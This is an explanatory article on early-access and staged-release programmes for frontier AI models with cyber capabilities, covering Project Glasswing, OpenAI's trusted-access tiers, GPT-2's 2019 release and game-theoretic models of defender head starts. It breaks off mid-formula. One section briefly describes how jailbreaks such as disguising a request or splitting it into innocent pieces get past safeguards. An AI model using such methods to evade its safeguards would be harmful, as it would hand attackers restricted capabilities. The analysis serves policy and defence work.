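# Early-access programmes for frontier AI models with dual-use capabilities

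## What an early-access programme is and why developers use one

An early-access programme gives selected users access to an AI model, or a less restricted version of it, before or instead of the public. In April 2026, for example, Claude Mythos Preview, then the most capable model from the American developer Anthropic, was available to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, but not to the public (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). At the start, Anthropic had no plan for a general release. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described a model that could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

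An early-access programme is often the first stage of a staged release, in which a developer gradually gives a model more users or capabilities and decides after each stage whether to continue. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019. Two months after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic took a further step by launching Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Safeguards are measures that stop misuse of a released model, such as trained refusals, monitoring and account checks. Other programmes do not end in a public release.

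### Dual-use capability

A dual-use capability is an ability that serves both protective and harmful ends. Biology has some, and computer security has a great many.

Suppose a model reads the code of a web server and discovers that a certain malformed request makes the program overwrite its own memory. It writes a short report with the faulty line, the request that triggers the fault, and perhaps an exploit, which is code or a method that uses the flaw to attack a system. The people who maintain the server need all of it. They use the line number to find the fault, and they run the exploit before and after the repair to check that the repair works. An attacker could use the same report to break into any server that still runs the old code. In a similar real case from the Glasswing announcement, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls. The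 flaw let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it, and OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched it.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned to see Mythos Preview turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine these into a complete one. But defenders need exploits too, to judge how serious a flaw is and to test a fix, so a model that could only find flaws, and never exploit them, would be a worse tool for them.

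The wording of a request does not establish who is asking. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. OpenAI presents this as a defensive task, checking that a repair has worked. The request does not state that purpose, and an attacker could have typed the same words. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refused, while the version for verified defenders wrote the exploit. OpenAI argues more generally in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. If that is right, choosing the users is itself a safety measure, and an early-access programme is one way of doing it.

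### Four purposes under one name

People use "early access" for at least four different arrangements. Even a single programme can have several labels. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, a short product page, uses "early access", "head start" and "gated research preview" for the same thing. Distinguishing the arrangements matters because they produce different evidence.

The familiar kind of early-access programme is the commercial beta test, in which a company lets some customers try an unfinished product so that it can fix what annoys them. Codex Security, an OpenAI tool that scans code and proposes repairs, went through a private beta from about October 2025 and then a more open research preview. Such a test can show how often the tool raises false alarms and whether customers find it worth having. It reveals very little about misuse, because the testers are using the product for their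 work and have no reason to attack it.

In external safety testing, the developer gives a model to government institutes, specialist firms or independent researchers, who look for dangerous abilities and for ways around the safeguards. Getting a working attack out of the model proves that it can be done, but a tester who fails for two weeks has not shown that a longer attempt or a different tester would also fail.

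Glasswing's main purpose was to give defenders a head start, meaning a period when they have access to a capability before attackers do. Anthropic's security researchers expect models of this kind to favour defenders in the long run, but they concede that attackers could gain in the short run if developers release the models carelessly. They therefore wanted defenders to begin work on the most important systems before similar models became widely available. In June 2026, the company expected that to happen within 6 to 12 months. Developers can count the flaws found and fixed through such a programme, but they can't directly measure how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used, which would be the most useful figure.

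Standing access for vetted professionals, usually called trusted access, need not begin before a model's public release. The developer checks users' identity and purpose and gives them access with fewer refusals, which can continue long after the public has a restricted version of the same model. OpenAI began its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and in April announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme addresses a complaint from some of OpenAI's security partners, reported in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, that earlier models sometimes refused legitimate questions. From standing access, a developer can learn which refusals obstruct honest work and, if it keeps logs, how often verified users misuse their access.

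An early-access programme can turn into permanent trusted access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into the "Specialized Access" tier of its Cyber Verification Program, a standing scheme for security professionals. However, months of trouble-free use by 50 vetted organisations are a poor guide to what the public would do with the same model, because those organisations were never trying to break it.

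### What a developer can vary

The most visible control is admission. Anthropic picked about 150 organisations itself for its June expansion, and estimated that for most of its partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. OpenAI prefers identity checks and published criteria, which it aims to automate, and says it does not want to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Both also look at how well users protect themselves, since someone who steals a vetted user's password can bypass the vetting. Anthropic's new partners had to meet its security requirements before joining, and from 1 June 2026 OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to adopt phishing-resistant logins.

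A developer also chooses which version of the model to hand over. OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber "cyber-permissive", meaning that it trained the model to refuse fewer security requests. It did not intend this first preview to be significantly more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the Mythos model for vetted organisations and the public Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and the gaps between their test scores come from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

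Safeguards can also vary by user. They include refusals trained into the model and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and flag or block risky ones. OpenAI's React demonstration seems to show both. Standard GPT-5.5 either returned a notice about possible cybersecurity risk, presumably triggered by a classifier, or declined in its own words and offered a harmless substitute, such as a scanner for affected versions. Classifiers can block legitimate security work if set too strictly or let attacks through if set too loosely. Users can also get past a model's safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompting method such as disguising the purpose of a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. If a public model and a restricted one share the same underlying model, a thorough jailbreak of the public one gives an attacker much of the capability that vetting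 was meant to restrict.

Verified users still face limits. In a second OpenAI example, a user asked to run the React exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack workflow and tried it on a local test machine.

A developer that keeps no record of what users ask has little chance of noticing that a vetted account is being misused. But many businesses want "zero data retention", under which the provider stores nothing, and OpenAI warns that its permissive models may come with limits on such use. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It plans to run this monitoring on data held in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, it lets some security customers who already had zero data retention keep it.

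The remaining controls are how long each step lasts and what conditions must be met before the next. Glasswing had no end date; Anthropic expected it to run for many months and promised a public report within 90 days. Wider release depended on progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which Anthropic planned to try first on a less risky model. On 2 June 2026, the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general access to Mythos-level capabilities. It released Fable 5 only a week later, on 9 June. The safeguards may have been nearly finished, but a condition like "highly robust" has no numerical threshold, and the developer that sets it also judges whether it has been met.

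### The life of a software flaw

Finding a software flaw protects users only after someone reports it to the maintainers, the maintainers write a patch, and users install the patch. A flaw that is still unknown to the people who could fix it is called a zero-day.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the guide to a public tally of the company's findings in open-source software, divides the path from discovery to patch into more stages. A "candidate" is any crash or suspicion that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms then separate the real flaws from the false alarms, and someone sends a report to the maintainer, who may or may not acknowledge it. A flaw is "patched upstream" when a fix has landed in the original project. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, roughly one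 in eight. Some of the reports were no doubt recent, so the share should rise, but the number of vulnerabilities found is a poor guide to the number fixed.

Outsiders can't inspect a flaw while it is secret, so Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint computed from the full text. Once the text is public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic had that exact text on the earlier date. This doesn't show whether the flaw was real or serious.

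Users remain exposed to a flaw until they install the patch that fixes it. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) calls the time between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap". She works at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. When a product includes someone else's code, users can wait longer, because the product's maker must first add the fix to the product. Attackers can also find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Silvanovich argues that AI models have made this comparison so quick that defenders should expect attacks almost as soon as a patch is released, though she calls this an imperfect model of what attackers do.

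Software flaws are usually handled through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer and publishes it only after a set time, often 90 days. The secrecy gives the maintainer time to fix the flaw. Project Zero (2019) concluded that vendors had taken too long when there was no deadline. In its tally, vendors fixed 1,629 flaws within 90 days and 238 more within a 14-day grace period, while 60 became public with no patch available. Vendors had therefore fixed 96.9% of the flaws by the end of the grace period.

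From 2021, Project Zero waited up to 30 days after a timely patch before publishing the technical details, so that users had time to install it. Under the *90+30 policy*, a vendor that needed slightly longer could ask for a grace period, and if it released a patch within 104 days, Project Zero would publish the details on day 120. For flaws that attackers were already using, the deadline was seven days. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would also disclose, within about a week of each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline expired, but the 90-day rule for the details did not change.

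In November 2026 both Project Zero and Anthropic changed their deadlines for disclosing vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old window was based on the assumption that fixes moved at human speed and that two people rarely found the same flaw, whereas now, if one model can find a bug, another is likely to find it too. From 1 January 2027 Anthropic will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero will keep its 90-day window for now, then shorten it to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

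Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to withhold details after a patch, which matters for any head start. Project Zero has dropped its extra 30-day delay, arguing that the patch reveals the flaw and the delay only creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. If Silvanovich is right about how fast attackers now work, that wait protects users less than it seems to.

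Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly switching to a shorter deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". Anthropic offers maintainers suggested patches and agrees on a pace with them before sending a large batch of reports. The flaws it reported in 2026 nominally keep the 90-day deadline, but by mid-November some high- and critical-severity ones had passed it without being published, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days.

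## GPT-2: the first staged release, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and, in the same post, declined to release it. GPT-2 generated text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and it could continue a news story for several paragraphs. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 8 million web pages. Even on familiar topics such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage only about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

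OpenAI worried that people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. None of these concerns involved software flaws. The same fluency would help writing assistants and translation software. OpenAI published a much smaller version with a technical paper, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later helped to found Anthropic.

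### Four sizes in nine months

In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no timetable but promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It first described a staged release in an update that May, saying it would publish a family of models, smallest first, so that people could study each one and OpenAI could look at the effects before releasing the next. It released the 124-million-parameter model in February, the 355-million model in May and the 774-million model in August. (OpenAI originally gave the first two sizes as 117 and 345 million.) The full model followed on 5 November, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

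OpenAI also ran an early-access programme. From May, it shared the two largest versions with partners in AI and security research, well before the public could download either. By August it had named four research partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. It also published a standard legal agreement so that other developers could share unreleased models in the same way.

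OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed before the May release: how easily different users could generate coherent text with each model size, how much work a person still had to do, how soon others were likely to replicate and publish the model, what uses it had seen or could infer, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. In August, OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. It did not say how serious a finding would have to be to change the plan. Anthropic's condition for a wider release of Mythos-level models, seven years later, also lacked a threshold.

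### What OpenAI learned between the steps

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In the results available by August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out some of GPT-2's samples for readers to see, to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the 72% figure partly reflects human selection. Kreps and colleagues later published a study in which GPT-2 continued the opening of a real news story. Readers found the result at least as credible as the original, according to the survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024).

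For the final decision, the Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of text from different model sizes out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small last increase made it more inclined to release the full model. That increase is a fair reason to think the November release added little risk, but it leaves out the risk added by the August release of the 774-million-parameter model, when the score rose by 0.65 points rather than 0.19. A developer that compares each new model only with its last release can approve a long series of small increases without considering whether it would have approved them all at once. The survey also did not measure harm, and readers who find an article credible do not necessarily change their minds.

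Terrorism researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on chosen texts) for four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each. This showed that an extremist group could do the same, but not that any group had, or that machine-written propaganda would recruit more people than what extremists already wrote themselves.

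The main technical defence people hoped for was detecting synthetic text. In August, OpenAI reported that automatic detectors reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s, and it thought a deployed system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. It would need such high accuracy because people write most text. Suppose a website has a million posts, of which 10,000 are synthetic, and its detector misclassifies 5% of both synthetic and genuine posts. It catches 9,500 synthetic posts but also flags 49,500 genuine ones. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

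By November OpenAI had a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but it considered that rate too low for the detector to be used on its own. Output from larger models was harder to detect, and fine-tuning a model lowered accuracy further. OpenAI published the detector anyway to help researchers, and acknowledged that this would also help people trying to evade it.

Finally, OpenAI watched for misuse. It saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. In November it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Misuse of GPT-2 was particularly hard to detect because anyone who downloaded the model could run it on their own computer, where OpenAI kept no logs.

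Most of this evidence did not depend on the public stages. Cornell and Middlebury were partners with early access, and OpenAI built its detector in-house, so all three could have done the same work if the public had never received the smaller models. The public stages could add evidence of how people behaved once they had the model. They provided a good deal of evidence about benign use. Within months, outsiders had built a website for trying the model and a tool that completed computer code. The evidence on misuse was only the absence of known cases, over intervals of about three months, with models weaker than the full one. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent, so months without known misuse of the 355-million-parameter model were weak evidence about the full model.

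### The replications

In February 2019, OpenAI wrote that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but that withholding the model would initially limit how many did so and give the field time for discussion. The value of each month's delay therefore depended on how hard the model was to copy.

In June, Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time, announced that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Google gave him free access to the expensive part, a large cluster of its AI chips, through a programme for researchers. Leahy said he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

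Leahy changed his mind after people, including some at OpenAI, engaged with him. With OpenAI's help, he also discovered that his copy was much worse than the original. On one standard test of word prediction, where lower is better, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47. In his *Addendum*, Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released. He still kept it private, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model. The first well-known replication was therefore less of a threat than it had appeared, and small undocumented choices in training had mattered a lot. However, Leahy believed that he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix.

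By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Some had openly decided to hold models back. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, chose not to release the large version, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the largest versions of Grover, a similar model they had built to study machine-written news. OpenAI took this as a sign that developers could coordinate, though with difficulty, but this kind of coordination fails as soon as one capable group disagrees.

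That same month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, adapted Grover's code, collected a set of web pages similar to GPT-2's and published a 1.5-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. It predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, but Google again provided it. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that if the two students could do this, so could an overwhelming number of others, and that defenders needed large models because these were the best tools for spotting generated text.

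Withholding the full-sized model was therefore effective for about six months. Between August and November, OpenAI withheld something that a determined person could get elsewhere. In November it acknowledged that others had released even larger models, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. By then the test case was probably more useful than the remaining delay. Copying GPT-2 later became cheaper, and *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) puts the cost of training a model of its class from scratch at around $20.

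### The criticism of the time

Many people thought OpenAI was warning of danger to get publicity. It had briefed selected journalists under embargo, which is normal practice, but this meant that many stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. The Next Web suggested the headline should have been "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator".

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made a more substantial case for releasing the model in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He thought the evidence of danger was thin. OpenAI's featured sample was a story about English-speaking unicorns, and Zhang pointed out that a nonsensical prompt makes nonsense in the answer harder to notice. Even so, the story gave the unicorns one horn in its first sentence and four in the next. He thought none of the published samples was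 good enough for direct misuse. He also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy, which would slow research and make its claims harder to check.

OpenAI had already answered part of this in its announcement, which said that it had picked the samples by hand but believed they were fairly representative. Zhang later corrected his article on this point, because he had linked to the wrong page of raw output and the right one was much closer to the selected stories. OpenAI answered the complaint about openness by saying that researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long argued over what to publish, and that AI would eventually need norms for this too. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied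 so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published a day after the announcement, set out the case for release but took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model.

Zhang argued that society has to restrict access to physically destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once everyone knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. This was a reasonable argument about GPT-2, but it does not apply to models that write exploits, because an exploit works on an unpatched server whether or not the owner knows about exploits. Zhang accepted a short delay for especially risky deceptive tools, as long as the developer committed to a release date in advance, which OpenAI never did.

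Later writers viewed staged release more favourably than the way OpenAI ran it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, describes GPT-2's staging as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because testers picked by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering findings. Looking back in 2024, Clark concluded that a person can correctly predict what is coming and still have little chance of predicting when. His point holds for machine-written text, which became common well after GPT-2.

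### From downloads to hosted access

OpenAI could not have reversed any of its four releases, and the same is true of open-weight releases today. Publishing a model's weights, the parameters it needs to run, gives everyone who downloads them a complete copy. They can run the model without the developer's knowledge, fine-tune it as Middlebury did, and pass it on. If a partner had discovered something alarming on 6 November 2019, the day after the final release, OpenAI could have deleted its own files but not the copies other people had downloaded.

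For GPT-3, the next model in the series, OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers. In 2020 it opened a private beta with a waiting list, and admitted users sent prompts over the internet and received the answers. It used a waiting list again in 2022 for DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Hosted access lets a developer see how people use the model, add a filter overnight, close an abuser's account or shut the model off. The developer can also admit people gradually and stop if something goes wrong. It can therefore act on much of what it learns after release, whereas OpenAI needed its evidence before each step of the GPT-2 release.

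Even then, withdrawing access does not recall the spam, pictures or exploits that a user has already saved, and it does not affect a rival's copy of the capability. The weights can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI, a British company, first released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later. They leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which made the release as irrevocable as GPT-2's.

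## Proposals to give defenders access first, and when a head start helps

Hosted access let developers give different users different versions of a model, so they had to decide who should get the most capable version and how early. A 2025 framework proposed a method called "differential access", which means shaping access to AI with advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The framework criticised developers for usually judging a capability by its harmful uses and seldom checking which defenders could safely have it. It also raised concerns about an "offensive overhang", in which attackers steal or build a powerful model while most defenders have nothing comparable.

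### Differential access

The framework has three approaches, which get stricter as models get more dangerous. Under "promote access", which is for lower-risk capabilities, the developer opens the model to everyone or encourages defenders to adopt it through early access, discounts or technical help. Under "manage access", the developer sorts users into tiers. In a sample version, the makers of operating systems and security products get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can ask for an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not for a detailed plan to attack a particular target. Everyone else gets a model with safeguards against dual-use requests. "Deny by default" is for extreme cases, such as a model that gives poorly resourced hackers the abilities of a state. Only a few closely monitored defenders can use such a model. The developer can still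 help others indirectly, for example by running simulated attacks on their systems and reporting the results to them.

To choose between these approaches, a developer first scores the model's skills on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A score of 0 means no skill, 3 matches a practitioner with several years' experience, and 6 matches a well-resourced state. The developer bases its level of caution on the highest score, so it treats a model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another as a 5.

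The developer then rates possible users on maturity (how well they protect themselves and how readily they can adopt AI) and on criticality (how much other people depend on them). Companies such as Apple and Microsoft rate high on both, which makes them "keystone defenders". Many energy companies are critical but immature. Independent researchers are less critical but adopt new tools quickly. They would be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities increased sharply, because they are numerous and hard to supervise.

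The model's skill should also suit the user's job. A model that finds unknown flaws in code is more useful to a software company than to the team that handles cyber intrusions at a power station. Access alone does little for some defenders. A power company may have decades-old control systems cut off from outside networks and no staff who understand AI, so the framework recommends providing access through the firms that supply and monitor such systems.

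One detailed proposal, a "rapid response force" of keystone defenders, closely resembles Glasswing, which Anthropic launched the following year. The proposal aims to find flaws before software ships, because attackers with AI may exploit a flaw in released software long before a company with a billion users can get a patch installed. This requires a model that is good at finding and repairing flaws, and the participation of the companies whose code everyone else runs.

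Because the group is small and the model risky, the developer manages access. It checks identities, monitors use and may remove capabilities the group does not need, such as those in biology, in case an insider misuses them. The members build and test tools together, perhaps with government agencies and bodies such as the Linux Foundation. Many members are competitors, so they need a way to keep proprietary information private, and governments may have to assure them that cooperating will not break competition law.

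The scheme has no rule for when the group's privileged access should end. Elsewhere, the framework suggests that developers could agree to give major software makers 90 days to search their own products for flaws with a new model. That matches the traditional deadline in coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but 90 days may not be the right length for a model that finds thousands of flaws, even if it works for one.

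### A game with three players

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate how long defenders should have a model to themselves. Their game has a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and commits to releasing its new model to both sides at once, giving it to the defender a chosen number of weeks early, or withholding it from both. The defender and attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, and the defender wants to prevent it. The laboratory wants the defender to do well, but its own payoff falls by a fixed amount for every week it keeps the model from the attacker.

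For each policy, the researchers solve the contest backwards from the last week to the first to find the damage when both sides play as well as they can. They then subtract the laboratory's loss from delay to find the policy that leaves it best off, which is its equilibrium choice.

The attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and use it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If each side makes one attempt a week at its next step, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the step takes 1/p weeks on average. A better AI model raises p, which shortens the average time.

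With the rates the game uses for Mythos Preview, the attacker has a 0.31 chance each week of finding a flaw and a 0.26 chance of building an exploit, so the two steps take about 7 weeks on average (1/0.31 + 1/0.26). The defender finds flaws at the same rate, has a weekly chance of 0.31 of writing a patch and 0.37 of testing it, and needs one week to ship it, which takes about 10 weeks in all. Installation adds another 9, based on an industry average of 63 days, for a total of about 19. With the rates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the attacker would need about 39 weeks and the defender about 44, including the same 9 for installation. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview cuts the attacker's time by about 82% but the defender's by only 56%, because a better model does not make users install patches sooner.

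In this sense, equal gains in AI help attackers more, though the effect on damage in the game is smaller. The defender loses 1 point for a week of attacks on one completely unpatched flaw. As both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's score improved slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides run faster and stay in the same place. When the defender had Mythos and the attacker still had Claude Opus 4.6, the model before it, the score improved to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26. The defender gained much more from having a better model than the attacker did than from both sides improving equally.

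The attacker can also wait for the patch and use the comparison that Silvanovich warned about, which an early-access programme cannot prevent.

### What "80–95%" means

Nobody can directly observe the weekly chance that a given model helps someone finish an exploit, so Landolt and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1, estimate it. They adapted the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert judgements, by having GPT-5.1 play five experts: a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The panel received test scores for attacking and repairing software, data on how quickly attackers exploit patched flaws, and the developers' documentation. Each expert then estimated the rates for five AI models. The game used the experts' average estimate as each model's rate and their disagreement as its uncertainty.

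The paper's main result is that "a pre-release is the lab's equilibrium choice in 80–95% of posterior draws". The researchers examined four transitions from one AI model to the next. For each transition, they drew 150 sets of rates at random from bell curves around the panel's averages, solved the game for each set, and counted how often the laboratory did best by giving the defender a head start of at least one week. This happened in about 143 of the 150 draws for the transition from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, and in 120 for the transition from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The panel's estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap, so in some draws the newer model may have been hardly better than the older one, leaving little reason to give it to the defender early.

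The percentage therefore describes how often the answer stays the same when the panel's estimates vary by about as much as its members disagreed, not the probability that an early-access programme reduces attacks. All five members were the same language model in different roles, so they may share a mistake that their disagreement would not reveal. "Posterior" usually describes estimates updated on observed data, but these rates are a language model's estimates based on test scores.

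The draws also leave the rest of the game fixed. All of them used a delay cost of 0.05 points a week, which the researchers chose from the range where the laboratory's best window was neither zero nor the maximum. That choice matters because the delay cost is the only thing in the game that favours releasing the model, since the only defender already has access. For the step to Mythos, a head start remained the best policy at every delay cost the researchers tried, though its length changed.

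The length also depends heavily on the number of flaws. The median best window for Mythos was 12 weeks with one flaw, and the best window was 24 weeks with two. The game becomes too large to solve with more than a few flaws, while real programmes deal with thousands. Landolt and colleagues say their calibration supports a strategy, not a precise duration. That seems right, and I would not use either number to set a release date.

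Finally, the attacker in the game never gets the new model early through theft or a partner's leak, and no other laboratory builds an equal one before the release. A 24-week window therefore always gives the defender a 24-week advantage. The researchers leave competition between laboratories to future work.

### The private cost of delay

The laboratory in the game counts all damage to defenders as its own loss. A real company loses revenue while it withholds a model, but other people suffer most of the damage if it releases too soon. If the company counts only half of that damage, it will choose the same window as a laboratory that counts all of it but has delay costs twice as high. In the game, higher delay costs mean shorter windows.

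Landolt and colleagues accept this objection. They write that the window a laboratory chooses can fall short of the best one for society. They leave the remedy to mechanism design, the study of rules and payments that make a private choice match a public goal, and do not propose a rule themselves. A regulator could presumably set a minimum window or make developers liable for some of the harm, but either would require better estimates of the damage than the game provides.

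Developers can also profit from delay. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that controlled access protects a developer's subscription revenue, its data on how people use the model and its customers' dependence on it. A company that earns enough from restricted access may keep a model restricted for longer than security requires. This makes it hard to tell from a company's incentives alone whether its early-access window is too short or too long.

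### A simple example

The following calculation is only an illustration and is separate from the model of Landolt and colleagues. Suppose defenders need D days from first access to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed. Attackers get the same capability on the day of general release, after a head start of H days, and need another X days to produce a working attack. The number of days on which attackers can use the flaw is then:

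exposure = max(0, D − H − X)

Let X be 5 days and H be 63 days. (The 63-day installation time in the game is a different quantity.) Defenders who need 60 days finish before the general release, so they are not exposed. Those who need 120 days are exposed for 120 − 63 − 5 = 52 days. Without a head start, the two groups would be exposed for 55 and 115 days.

Each extra day of head start removes one day of exposure until the head start reaches D − X, after which more days make no difference. The faster defenders in the example needed only 55 of their 63 days, but the slower ones would need 115 days to avoid exposure entirely. If both groups matter, a developer has to decide whether to keep the first group waiting for the second. A real programme will also have some members who take far longer than 120 days.

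The head start ends when attackers get equivalent capabilities from any source, even if the developer's planned release is still weeks away. The table gives the days of exposure if someone leaks the restricted model to attackers on day 20, or if a rival releases an equally capable model on day 30.

| | Defenders need 60 days | Defenders need 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| No head start | 55 | 115 |
| Full 63-day head start | 0 | 52 |
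| Leak on day 20 | 35 | 95 |
| Rival's release on day 30 | 25 | 85 |

The leak does more damage here because it comes earlier, but leaks and rival releases also differ in who can see and use the model. A rival's public release is visible to everyone, and defenders outside the programme can use the rival's model too. A leak may reach only the thieves, and if the developer does not notice it, the programme continues to exclude most defenders after some attackers already have the model.

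Slow patching limits a head start in another way. Suppose defenders spend 30 of the 120 days finding the flaw and 90 fixing it and getting the fix installed. If the model made discovery instant, D would fall to 90 and exposure to 22 days, and better flaw-finding could not reduce exposure further. If the new reports then overwhelmed the maintainers and added 30 days to each repair, exposure would return to 52 days. This is a realistic worry because few of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported had known patches.

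D also includes the time an organisation takes to start using the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there are no standard methods for checking their quality, and that attackers have no such constraint. A water company that spends two months approving a tool could lose nearly all of a 63-day head start before it scans any code.

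The formula can underestimate exposure because it assumes that attackers cannot begin until they have the new model. A patch can reveal the flaw sooner. Suppose a vendor ships its patch on day 40, and users finish installing it on day 120. An attacker who can work out the flaw from the patch in 5 days, using an older model, can attack from day 45. Exposure is then 75 days, even with the full head start. A programme that finds flaws before software ships, as the rapid response force was meant to do, avoids this problem for new code but not for code already in use.

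### When attackers may already have a substitute

Commey addresses the gap in the game by letting attackers obtain a substitute at an unpredictable time. One rate covers every route: theft, leaks, a rival's release, access through an intermediary, or developing a similar model themselves. For a head start to help, the chosen defenders must put their protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is:

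μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

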